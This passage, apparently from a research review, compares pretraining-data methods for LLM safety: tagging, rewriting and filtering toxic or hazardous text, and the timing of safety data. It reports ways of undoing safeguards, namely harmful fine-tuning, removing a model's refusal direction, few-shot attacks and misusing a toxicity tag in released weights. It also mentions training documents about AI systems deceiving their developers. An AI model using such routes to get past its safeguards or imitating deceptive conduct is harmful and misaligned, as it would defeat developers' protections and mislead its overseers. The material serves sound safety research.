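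For SafeLM, Maini and colleagues scored text with two classifiers and used the higher score. They chose this rule to miss as little unsafe text as possible, and accepted that it would flag more harmless text. When they tested possible classifiers, one Llama model rated an article about motorised sunglasses four out of five for risk, citing self-harm and radiation. They did not use that model for the final scores.

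Wrongly tagging a document as toxic does less damage than wrongly removing it, because the model can still learn facts and vocabulary from the document. Some damage remains, though. If a classifier often flags African-American English, the model learns to associate the dialect with the toxic tag and may avoid it when generating text with the non-toxic tag. The studies of tagging toxic text described here did not measure this effect on dialects.

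### Leaving out the tag or using the bad one

Much of the protection disappears when the prompt has no tag, and MEDA and INST models were then more toxic than filtered ones at every size tested. This is somewhat surprising for INST, because only about 0.6% of its untagged training samples had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, compared with 4.1% of the whole corpus. Some of what the model learned from tagged toxic text probably carries over to untagged text. Most of the untagged samples also had intermediate scores, since INST tagged nearly all the cleanest ones.

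A company that runs a model on its own servers can add the good tag to every prompt and block the bad one. Korbak and colleagues likewise prevented their models from generating the bad tag. If the developer releases the weights, anyone can leave out the good tag, perhaps without knowing it exists. Filtering avoids this problem because the model's lower toxicity doesn't depend on the prompt.

Anyone with the weights can also use the bad tag to generate toxic text. In the example with label errors, the tag raises the share of toxic output from 4% to 62.5%. The NVIDIA researchers acknowledge that their toxic tag could be used this way. A developer could label only clean text instead, but toxic text would then remain in the untagged part of the corpus.

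Further training can also weaken the protection. SafeLM's instruction data included some tagged examples to preserve the tag's meaning. The longer comments used by Minder and colleagues did not prevent the weakening. Direct harmful requests succeeded about 2% of the time before fine-tuning on chemistry lessons and between 20% and 60% of the time afterward, across all their models, including those without comments. Mixing 5% safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2%.

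Minder and colleagues also removed the direction in each model's activations that controls refusals. Every model became vulnerable, but those trained with comments lost the most resistance. They suggest that a clearer internal representation of harmful behaviour may be easier for an attacker to manipulate. Training on toxic text without comments would carry the same risk if it makes the direction for toxicity more distinct.

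## Rewriting harmful text and teaching refusals during pretraining

Besides deleting or tagging a harmful document, a developer can replace it with new text on the same subject. The model then learns about the subject without training on the original wording, and the new text can explain what was wrong with the original. Maini and colleagues tested this in the study that introduced the harmfulness tag and SafeBeam. In their 1.7-billion-parameter models, replacing unsafe text gave the best result, followed by keeping it and then deleting it.

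### From a safety score to new training text

They first gave each document a safety score from 0 to 5, where a higher score means less safe. GPT-4o-mini labelled a sample, and two cheaper classifiers scored the rest. The scale covers far more than abuse:

| Score | Examples of what earns it | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Kept |
| 1 | Mild profanity such as "damn"; references to alcohol | Rewritten |
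| 2 | Minor insults; financial advice without a disclaimer; a passing mention of politics or religion | Rewritten |
| 3 | Stereotypes; non-graphic sexual content; moderate violence | Rewritten |
| 4 | Slurs; extremist beliefs; detailed references to crime | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |
| 5 | Hate speech; threats; instructions for illegal acts | Turned into refusals and moral lessons |

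Llama-3.1-8B produced more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten text, in formats such as podcast scripts, textbook chapters and conversations between friends. The prompts required it to keep all the ideas, explain why any sensitive one was sensitive, and make every sentence harmless even out of context. One original was a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains that it shows a painful part of history connected to racism. The original describes an atrocity but is not itself abusive, so the rewriting does much more than remove toxic language.

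The refusal dialogues are based on the most harmful pages. One speaker asks for something harmful, and the other politely declines, explains why and, where possible, suggests an alternative. For instance, a page about breaking into email accounts might become a conversation in which a student asks a teacher how to read a classmate's messages. The teacher refuses because this would violate the classmate's privacy, and suggests talking to the classmate instead.

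The moral education texts are these dialogues rewritten as ordinary web articles. The email example might become a short piece on why people should respect each other's privacy online, with no request or refusal in it.

### The data ablation

To see what each kind of data contributed, Maini and colleagues pretrained models on different mixtures and then gave them instruction tuning that included examples of refusals. They measured the attack success rate after the same benign fine-tuning on school mathematics as in the tag comparison:

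| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after benign fine-tuning | Change from the row above | Average accuracy on nine general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% | | 42.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 | 42.7% |
| The same, plus rewritten text | 33.6% | −10.2 | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | −8.5 | not given |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 | 42.9% |

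The last attack success rate is uncertain because Maini and colleagues report 20.0% in the text but 23.0% in the chart of the same results. If the chart is right, moral education lowered the rate by only 2.1 points. With either figure, it contributed less than rewriting or refusals, although Maini and colleagues credit it with the largest gain.

The headline result in the abstract, a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%, also depends on the harmfulness tag and SafeBeam.

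A model could also reach a low attack success rate by refusing almost everything. Maini and colleagues checked for this with 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, and found that safety pretraining did not make the model less helpful. However, they mention a modest loss of helpfulness from excessive refusals in their introduction.

### Before and after safety tuning

They also followed the standard and safety-pretrained models through three stages of training. The figures are attack success rates:

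| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The paper compares the standard base model, which complied in 44% of cases, with the safety-pretrained one, which complied in 11%. The chart shows that the 11% figure requires SafeBeam. With ordinary decoding, the safety-pretrained base model still complied in 29% of cases.

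After safety tuning, all the rates were close to zero, including the standard model's. The study therefore provides little evidence that better pretraining data makes safety tuning more effective. The requests may have been too easy to reveal a difference. *Beyond Safe Data* later tested the released SafeLM with stronger attacks.

The differences between the models returned after benign fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues describe the safety-pretrained model's increase as marginal, but its rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0%. Safety tuning had lowered the standard model's rate by 42.5 points, and only 5.3 points (12%) of that reduction remained after benign fine-tuning. The share that remained was 21% for the safety-pretrained model and 28% with SafeBeam. These percentages are rough because the base models were tested on completing harmful text, while the tuned models were tested on answering harmful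 requests.

Safety tuning lasted somewhat better in the safety-pretrained model, but it mostly wore off in both models. Much of the gap between them after benign fine-tuning reflects how the base models behaved before safety tuning. If detoxification wears off similarly, a model exposed to 4chan posts may drift back towards its higher starting toxicity.

### Why both sides can cite the study

Supporters of exposure can point to the rise from 38.8% to 43.8%. After the same later training, the model complied with harmful requests more often if unsafe text had been removed from its pretraining data, as they would expect if a model needs to learn about harm before it can avoid it.

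Supporters of cleaner data can point to the fall from 38.8% to 20.0%. The model at 20.0% was pretrained on none of the original text that scored above 0, yet it did much better than the model trained on all of it. The researchers could supply whatever the filtered model lacked without using slurs, threats or instructions for crimes.

The two results are compatible if a model benefits from learning about difficult subjects but does not need the original toxic text to do so. This would support keeping a toxic page's subject matter and discarding its language, but not adding raw 4chan posts.

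The ablation did not test all the original text plus the refusals and moral lessons, so it is unclear whether replacing the unsafe text helped or whether adding good examples would have been enough. *Alignment Pretraining* included a similar comparison for text about how AI systems behave. In its 6.9-billion-parameter base models, deleting such text and replacing it with other documents lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, while adding good examples to the unfiltered corpus lowered it to 9%. Doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone.

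### Why deleting unsafe text might hurt

Maini and colleagues argue that the filtered model did poorly because it was never trained on unsafe patterns and so did not learn how to respond to them. Several other explanations are possible.

The five-point difference between 38.8% and 43.8% could be chance. With 500 test requests, for example, its standard error would be about three points, before allowing for variation between training runs. The two published figures for the final model also differ by three points. The difference is therefore weak evidence that deletion does harm. The fall of 18.7 points from the filtered model to the one with rewritten text and refusals is much harder to attribute to chance.

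A narrower range of text may also have hurt the filtered model's performance. Keeping only documents that score 0 excludes pages with mild swearing or a passing mention of religion, as well as many harmless pages that the classifiers wrongly flagged. The model did not lose much general ability, since most of the corpus still scored 0 and average accuracy on the general benchmarks fell by only 0.1 points. But those benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they would not show whether the model had seen too few arguments, confessions or personal conflicts to interpret a harmful request. Researchers could test for this effect by instead removing an equal amount of harmless text on similar subjects.

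The ablation covers only the final stage, so it is also unclear when the filtered model fell behind. The model may have complied more often from the start, learned less from safety tuning, or lost more of that tuning during the mathematics training. Maini and colleagues' explanation fits best if the model learned less from safety tuning.

### Why the replacement text might help

The replacement text could have helped for reasons unrelated to understanding harm. Llama-3.1-8B had already had safety training, so a model trained on its writing could pick up its cautious style. The refusal dialogues also closely resemble both the safety tuning and the final test, in which a user asks for something harmful and a good answer declines. Including them in pretraining amounts to starting safety training early, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* directly examines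 that timing.

Better writing could account for part of the gain from rewriting. Average benchmark accuracy rose from 42.7% to 43.5% when the researchers added the rewritten text, though a difference this small could be chance. A useful control would be to have Llama rewrite documents that already scored 0, using the same formats. If that lowered the attack success rate as much, exposure to harmful subjects would not explain the drop.

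Rewriting doesn't necessarily preserve facts either. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the model trained with rewritten text scored 33.0%, compared with 34.6% for the model trained on filtered text and 35.2% for the model trained on all the original text. In the lynching example, the published part of the conversation leaves out the place and the year.

*Beyond Safe Data* reports a more controlled test whose result conflicts with the explanation. Its researchers created an artificial medical world in which drugs, alone or in pairs, cause known outcomes. A model may explain what a drug does, even if it causes heart failure, but must refuse to name a drug that would cause heart failure. The researchers pretrained 135-million-parameter models on about 2.5 billion tokens of text about this world and later fine-tuned them on harmless data. Attacks then succeeded 43.2% of the time against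 a model pretrained without the harmful statements and 62.0% of the time against one pretrained with those statements rewritten as warnings.

Rewriting did not do better than deletion, which suggests that seeing harmful material in a safe context is not enough to teach a model to handle it. A warning that connects a drug with heart failure can still teach the fact an attacker wants. The filtered model could also work out some of these facts from harmless statements about what each drug does. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought successful attacks close to zero, but cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%. Rewriting may work better for toxicity than for hazardous knowledge, since an insult usually contains no dangerous fact.

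### Rewriting a corpus to remove toxic language

Shao and colleagues tested rewriting on toxicity itself. Their method, HSPD, paraphrases hateful statements while trying to preserve the rest of their meaning. It works in three steps:

1. A prompt asks a language model, in the main experiment Qwen2.5 with three billion parameters, to rewrite the statement without toxicity.
2. A smaller model trained on hate speech runs alongside it. At each token, the method finds the words that the toxic model favours most strongly compared with the rewriting model, and makes them less likely.
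3. The method produces several versions at different levels of randomness and keeps the one with the best combination of low toxicity and similarity to the original.

The second step resembles DExperts, except that it cleans training data instead of a model's answers. For the selected words, it computes

new logit = z − α |z_toxic|

Here z is the rewriting model's logit and z_toxic is the toxic model's. The strength α depends on δ, a measure of how much the two models' predictions differ:

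α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

If the models agree completely, δ and α are both zero and nothing changes. α is about 0.41 when δ is 1, and approaches 1 as the disagreement grows. The method also penalises more words as α increases, up to a fixed limit.

The third step scores each version as

score = λ(1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) similarity

With λ at 0.5, the value used in the main experiment, a version with toxicity 0.10 and similarity 0.80 scores 0.85. It would rank above a less toxic but less faithful version with toxicity 0.02 and similarity 0.60, which scores 0.79.

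Shao and colleagues fine-tuned four existing models on the rewritten text and had them continue statements from ToxiGen. The table shows the probability of toxicity with 25 continuations per prompt, and the perplexity of the output according to LLaMA2-7B, where a higher number suggests less fluent text:

| Model | Toxicity, untreated | Toxicity, best rival method | Toxicity, HSPD | Perplexity, untreated | Perplexity, HSPD |
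|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% | 42% | 18% | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% | 28% | 16% | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% | 26% | 16% | 16.7 | 22.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 59% | 29% | 13% | 10.7 | 25.0 |

GPT2-XL's toxicity fell from 0.54 in the untreated model to 0.18. The abstract describes this as a reduction from 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the best rival method's result. GPT2-XL's toxicity also fell from 40% to 19% on statements about disability, a category left out of the rewritten data.

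The reduction in toxicity came with less varied and mostly less fluent output. The proportion of distinct three-word sequences fell by 42% to 54%, and accuracy on MMLU fell by one to four points. Some of the reduction in toxicity may therefore come from avoidance. Detoxify was also used both to help select the rewritten text and to score the models' output, which may make the method look more effective than it is.

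A simpler version of the method balanced toxicity and fluency better. On GPT2-XL, rewriting with the prompt alone lowered toxicity only to 48%. Adding the toxic model and generating just one rewrite of each text lowered it to 26%, with a perplexity of 15.9, slightly below the untreated model's. Most of the reduction in toxicity therefore did not require a loss of fluency, although distinct three-word sequences still fell by 30%. The toxic model made little difference when the rewriting model had seven billion parameters, so a larger model may need only the prompt.

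All four models were pretrained on ordinary web text, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning on rewritten text is effective for a model already exposed to toxic text. It does not show whether a model pretrained on rewritten text would be less toxic, or easier or harder to detoxify further.

In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 rewrite 100,000 post-and-reply pairs from the 4chan collection that Li and colleagues used. The rewriting lowered the average Perspective score from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 of conversations that Gemini wrote from scratch.

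The rewritten posts were about as varied as the originals. On one measure of overlap between texts, pairs of rewritten posts scored 0.0038 and pairs of originals 0.0037, compared with 0.012 for the conversations written from scratch. A smaller Gemini model fine-tuned on the rewritten posts answered 92% of questions about facts mentioned in the originals. The improvement from rewriting doesn't show which explanation is right, because the filtered model in the ablation may have suffered from too little variety, which rewritten text could have restored.

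However, Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting can take up to about a third of the computation needed to train a model on the same data, although developers can reuse the rewritten text and smaller models can do some of the rewriting.

Rewritten 4chan posts would also make a good control for the exposure experiment. Researchers could add the original posts to one model's pretraining data and the rewritten posts to another's, then apply the same detoxification to both. The two datasets would cover largely the same subjects, but only one would contain the abuse. If the model trained on the original posts still ended up less toxic for the same loss of capability, that would be much stronger evidence that exposure to toxic language itself helps.

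## When in pretraining a model meets harmful text

Li and colleagues varied how much 4chan text their models trained on, but not when in pretraining it appeared. Several later experiments varied when models saw harmful text or safety data, and showed that this timing can change how a model responds to the same post-training. These experiments mostly measure how models handle harmful requests, not toxic language.

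### Starting early, late or never

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reuses the safety data from SafeLM: rewritten harmful pages, refusals, moral lessons and, in one version, harmful text containing the warning tag. The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model received the safety data from the start. Two others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, then received the safety data. A fourth never received it, which amounts to filtering out all the harmful text.

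The researchers then measured attack success rates in the base models, after instruction tuning that included refusals, and after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics. They plot the rates but don't give the numbers, so the table gives only the starting point that produced the safest model. SafeBeam is the decoding method that discards continuations likely to lead to the warning tag.

| Stage | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, SafeBeam |
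|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | about 20% | 0% |

With ordinary decoding, the safe-only model, which never received the safety data, was the least safe base model. This agrees with the SafeLM ablation, where deleting unsafe text without replacing it gave the worst result. The safe-only model also answered 6.0% of TriviaQA questions correctly, while the model that had the safety data from the start answered 12.7%, though their average accuracy on seven benchmarks differed by only about one point.

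The best starting point after benign fine-tuning is less certain than the table suggests. The paper's text says about 20% is best, but its chart caption describes 0% and 20% as similarly good. SafeBeam usually works best with an early start, but when the researchers attacked the instruction-tuned models with text strings optimised to make them comply, it worked best with a start at 20% or 60%. With ordinary decoding, the starting point made no noticeable difference to how well these attacks worked.

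Starting earlier made harmful text easier to separate from safe text, though only slightly when the text was untagged. Linear probes on the last layer distinguished safe from unsafe web pages best in the model that had trained on tagged text from the beginning. That model was not the safest under ordinary decoding. It did best with SafeBeam, which directly uses the model's estimate of whether text is harmful. Separability may therefore be most valuable when the detoxification method uses it.

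The researchers suggest that a delay helps under ordinary decoding because the model first learns language and general knowledge, which gives the safety data something stable to build on. They did not test this. If they are right, a delay much shorter than 20% of 600 billion tokens, or 120 billion, might be enough. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed early checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a model of similar size. Probes could separate sentences with morally loaded words from neutral ones after about two billion tokens. After about ten billion, they could also separate sentences whose moral meaning depended on a combination of mild words, such as lying to protect someone and lying to humiliate them.

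### Timing or amount

Starting earlier also means training on more safety data. The model that started immediately trained on the mixture containing safety data for all 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20% of pretraining and 240 billion for a start at 60%. The researchers argue that timing must also matter, because more safety data did not consistently make models safer.

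This reply rules out the simplest alternative, that more safety data is always better, but there could still be a best amount. In the 4chan experiment, toxicity after steering fell and then rose as the share of toxic posts increased, even though timing played no part. A cleaner test would give every model the same number of safety tokens, packed more densely for models that start receiving them later.

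Minder and colleagues came closer to this in their experiment with first-person comments on harmful and harmless documents. One model learned the comments throughout pretraining, while another learned them only in the final stage, with the documents repeated as context. By the end of pretraining, both models had learned to predict exactly the same tokens.

The late comments were at least as good as the early ones at making the model resist harmful requests, but the early comments worked better for values. In the three-billion-parameter models, starting early lowered the share of risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by 19 percentage points compared with starting late. This gain depended on post-training answers written in the same style as the comments. Timing can therefore matter even when the amount is fixed, but the best time depends on the behaviour a developer wants to change. Minder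 and colleagues did not test whether toxic language behaves more like refusals or more like values.

### The last 500 million tokens

The web-text and safety-text models that Lu and colleagues compared were two of six branches from one checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B, which had trained on about 49 billion tokens. Each branch finished pretraining on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text:

- ordinary web text
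- web text selected with a different filter
- discussions of values and of how AI systems should behave
- safety text, with its harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques
- mathematical web text
- synthetic educational text

After identical SFT, which included examples of refusals, all six were similar in refusals, general ability and instruction following. The differences appeared during DPO, which made every branch refuse less. Lu and colleagues call this loss refusal erosion:

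refusal erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after DPO

They measured it with three sets of harmful requests, after removing any that also appeared in the sources of the safety text. The figures are percentage points:

| Test set | Erosion, web text | Erosion, safety text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
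| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

For the web branch, the average erosion is (11.7 + 33.0 + 51.9) / 3 = 32.2 points. Before DPO, this branch refused 89.5% of the requests and the safety branch refused 88.2%. Subtracting each branch's erosion leaves 57.3% for the web branch and 64.2% for the safety branch, so the safety branch went from slightly behind to about seven points ahead. It kept 73% of its original refusals, while the web branch kept 64%.

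The effect also appeared when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with reinforcement learning that taught both branches to find greatest common divisors. The branches learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. Pythia, a second model family, also lost less refusal with safety text after DPO, at 10.5 points compared with 25.3.

Some of the protection may come from a general tendency to refuse. The OLMo safety branch also refused more harmless requests, and the two branches' answers differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as rated by a classifier. In Pythia, however, the branches refused borderline harmless requests equally often, so excessive refusal probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

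The other four branches help to show which content mattered. The differently filtered web text and the mathematics gave no protection, and the discussions of values gave no consistent protection. Those discussions contained more explicit refusal wording than the safety text, so the safety text is unlikely to have worked by giving the model refusal phrases to imitate. Synthetic educational text gave partial protection, and after DPO its branch did not differ significantly from the safety branch in overall refusal. Clear, explanatory writing may therefore have contributed too, which weakens the case that harmful scenarios were essential.

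### Why the safety text had to come last

To separate content from order, Lu and colleagues trained two further branches on both the safety text and the differently filtered web text. Each branch saw the same 500 million tokens of each kind, in opposite orders. The figures again show refusal erosion in percentage points:

| Test set | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
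| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 34.8 | 50.7 |
| Average | 20.9 | 35.9 |

The branch trained on the safety text first lost 15 points more than the other branch, and about as much as branches never trained on that text. Another 500 million tokens of web text were enough to remove the benefit. If exposure alone were responsible, the two branches should have ended with similar scores.

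The size of the final window relative to earlier training also matters. At the 49-billion-token checkpoint, 500 million tokens added about 1% to what the model had already seen, and the safety text reduced erosion by 9.1 points on the unfiltered test sets. The same window reduced it by 3.0 points after 504 billion tokens of pretraining and by about 0.5 after four trillion. The 3.0-point reduction varied so much between seeds that it could be chance. If the proportion is what counts, a model pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, like Olmo 3, would need 59 billion tokens of safety text to match the original 1%.

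These results are consistent with the benefit of starting at 20% of pretraining, because every model in that experiment that received safety data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining. The only model that finished on safe text alone had never received the safety data, and it was the least safe before post-training. The two experiments would conflict only if a model did well after seeing safety data early and then training for a long time without it.

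Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found that early exposure also helps with data unrelated to safety. They mixed some of the post-training data, such as text about music, into pretraining, and later fine-tuned the models on something else, such as chemistry. Models pretrained on some of the music data forgot less of it, even when the total amount of music data was fixed. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) similarly advises developers to add specialised data as early as possible. But Feng and colleagues usually trained the models on the same kind of data again after pretraining, so their results support using the data both early and late, and don't show that the benefit of early exposure would last without the later training.

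### Harmful text with and without criticism

The exposure argument concerns harmful text alone, which neither of the two main timing experiments tested. SafeLM replaced or tagged harmful text, and Lu and colleagues used safety text that criticised it. The benefit may come from learning to connect harmful text with a judgement of it, which a raw 4chan post doesn't provide. Lu and colleagues did not separate the effects of the unsafe drafts and the critiques, which would have required one branch with only the drafts and another with only the critiques.

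Minder and colleagues found that their comments worked best when the model also learned the harmful documents around them, which gives some support to the idea that a model needs both. Harmful text with criticism may therefore help where the same text alone does not, but no experiment described here compares the two at the same point in pretraining.

*Alignment Pretraining* did vary the timing of bad examples without adding criticism to them. Its researchers generated documents about AI systems that choose misaligned actions, such as deceiving their developers, and added them at different stages. They then measured how often the models chose the misaligned option in multiple-choice scenarios:

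| When the documents appeared | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout pretraining | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Only in the last 9% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Only in a short extra stage at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% |

As the exposure argument predicts, the model that saw the documents throughout started out worse than the model without them and ended up better. Models exposed late started out worse and stayed worse. The pattern after post-training was the same on questions for which the researchers had generated no documents.

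The models in the second and third rows saw the same amount of this material in the last 9% of training, but the model in the second row had also seen about five billion tokens of it earlier. After post-training, its misalignment rate was 18 points lower than the other model's. The researchers suggest that early bad examples may have made the behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues argue for toxicity.

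This is the best evidence here that bad text can help even when no criticism accompanies it, but it comes from one training run per condition. The model with early exposure was also trained on about ten times as much of the synthetic text, so the effects of amount and timing again can't be separated. During the last 9%, its misalignment rate fell sharply even as it was trained on more bad examples, and the researchers could not explain why. The documents also describe the conduct of AI systems, and a model might generalize from them to its own behavior more readily than from an insult on a forum.

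If toxic language follows the same pattern, adding 4chan posts only at the end of pretraining would make a model more toxic without making it easier to detoxify. The 4chan experiment does not show whether this happens, since it did not compare adding the posts early with adding them late.

### What a test right after fine-tuning misses

A developer who tested the six OLMo branches straight after SFT would have had little reason to prefer any one of them. Feng and colleagues found the same problem in their music experiment. When they trained every model on the music data until it stopped improving, the amount of earlier exposure barely affected the immediate result but did affect how much the models retained after fine-tuning on chemistry.

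The 4chan experiment has the same gap, because Li and colleagues did not train their detoxified models further on harmless data. Such training could reduce or increase the exposed model's advantage after DPO.

Even text placed late in pretraining may have only a fragile effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues tested this in models with up to 110 billion parameters in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). In one experiment, they trained a model on 190 million tokens about ship dispatchers who follow a charter of rules instead of maximising profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

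Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit lowered this to 13%. In ordinary conversation, however, the two versions of the model showed equal knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about equally often, so a developer who only asked them about their principles would have missed the change in behaviour.

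## Whether the finding holds for knowledge and other unwanted behaviour

Developers also filter pretraining data for reasons other than toxicity, such as to keep a model from learning how to make weapons. Experiments suggest that filtering out dangerous knowledge is not a mistake, even if exposure to toxic text makes toxicity easier to control later. The evidence is mixed on whether exposure makes other kinds of unwanted behaviour easier to control.

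### Removing text about biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two blocklisted terms, such as "pathogen". These made up 8.4% of the pretraining documents, and many were harmless.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. On this version, the unfiltered model scored 36% and the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering had no clear effect on general ability.

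They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models protected by existing post-training methods. Further training on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

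The protection has limits. The attack used only about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining and took 17 hours on two GPUs, so a determined attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder for an attacker to obtain than computing power. The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and none of the tested defences withstood retraining combined with such passages in the prompt.

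### Why tone may differ from facts

To explain the contrast with toxicity, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that exposure may help developers control propensities, such as a tendency to write abuse, while filtering can durably suppress precise knowledge.

One of the proposal's two claims is that filtering protects against the return of knowledge but not of propensities. A plausible reason is that an attacker has to put back more to restore knowledge. Ten examples can't teach a model a thousand laboratory findings. But a model trained on filtered text has still learned what "stupid" means and how people quarrel, so ten examples may be enough to make it abusive. Sepahvand and colleagues restored part of GPT-2's toxicity with ten examples.

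The other claim, that exposure makes propensities easier to control, still rests mainly on the 4chan experiment and on the results of Maini and colleagues, whose model complied with harmful requests slightly more often after filtering. The amount an attacker has to restore is not evidence for or against this claim.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the first claim on two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one pretrained on ordinary data and one on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested them on 250 new requests. On average, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant, but it was much more vulnerable to few-shot attacks, which put examples of harmful compliance in the prompt.

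These results fit the proposal, but the two experiments differ in more than the kind of behaviour they target. The biology models were four times as large, and the filters, attacks and tests were different. The grader scored both whether a model tried to comply and how well it succeeded, so the compliance test partly measured knowledge. A cleaner comparison would be to remove biological text from one copy of a corpus and abusive text from another, train a model on each, and measure how much retraining each needs to match an unfiltered model.

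Replacement text also seems to work differently for knowledge. Maini and colleagues made their models safer by adding rewritten versions of harmful pages. O'Brien and colleagues added biology papers rewritten to contain false information, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. Adding these papers did not improve on filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on biothreat questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

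### Teaching a model to refuse what it doesn't know

The biology models had no instruction tuning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject missing from its training data. Rathi and Radford tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared three filters:

- Document filtering removes whole documents that a classifier considers medical.
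- Loss masking lets the model read medical tokens but not learn to predict them.
- Token removal replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

Token removal had by far the largest effect. At the largest model size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the model trained with token removal. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

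The knowledge was also harder to restore after token removal, taking 13 times as many tokens as after RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many. This supports the claim that filtering makes knowledge harder to restore, but how much harder depends heavily on how thorough the filter is.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the largest models to refuse medical questions in one sentence and answer ordinary requests. On new medical questions, the model trained with token removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Loss masking led to slightly fewer refusals than no filtering. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

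Some of that last problem came from the form of the refusal. When the researchers trained the models to output a single special token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused few ordinary requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on medical ones. Token removal still gave the best results. A model therefore doesn't always need to know about a subject to learn to refuse requests about it, and lacking that knowledge can even help.

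### Unfamiliar words and familiar insults

Rathi and Radford argue that these results don't contradict the findings on toxicity, because the two tasks are different. A model that never learned medicine only has to detect words it hasn't trained on to refuse medical questions. But toxic language mostly consists of familiar words. A toxicity filter might remove a post that calls immigrants "vermin", but the word will still appear in training data from pest-control websites. The model then has to recognise an abusive use of a familiar word after training on fewer examples of that use.

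The differences between the three filters fit this explanation. Only token removal keeps most medical words out of the model's input. With loss masking, they remain in the input, in context. Document filtering leaves many behind because medical words are scattered across pages on other subjects. In 37% of documents, more than 10% of the tokens were medical, but the document classifier flagged only 18% of documents. The filter therefore kept at least 19% of documents even though more than 10% of their tokens were medical.

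Rathi and Radford also tested the models with linear probes. The probes distinguished medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. But probes on the models trained with token filtering were much worse at separating neurology papers from infectious disease papers than probes on the unfiltered model. The token-filtered models seem to represent that a text is medical but little about what kind of medicine it concerns.

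This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The test on medical subfields used models with only 61 million parameters, while the refusal test used models with 1.8 billion. Probes on the small document-filtered model could distinguish the two subfields, yet document filtering gave the worst results in the main refusal test, so finer distinctions inside a model don't guarantee better refusals. Replacing medical words with invented ones that no model had seen would test the explanation more directly. If unfamiliarity is the cause, even an unfiltered model should then learn to refuse more reliably.

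If the explanation is right, it offers only coarse control. A model that has never learned medicine can refuse the whole subject, but would struggle to answer first-aid questions while refusing questions about poisoning. Detoxification usually needs finer control, since a developer may want the model to discuss a slur in a history lesson but not direct it at a user.

### Filtering text about misbehaving AI

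Rathi and Radford suggest that their results may extend to filtering out text that encourages misaligned behaviour, which is a propensity. *Alignment Pretraining* provides a test by removing most discussion of AI from the training data, along with stories about hostile robots and other non-human minds. The filter flagged 9.3% of pretraining documents.

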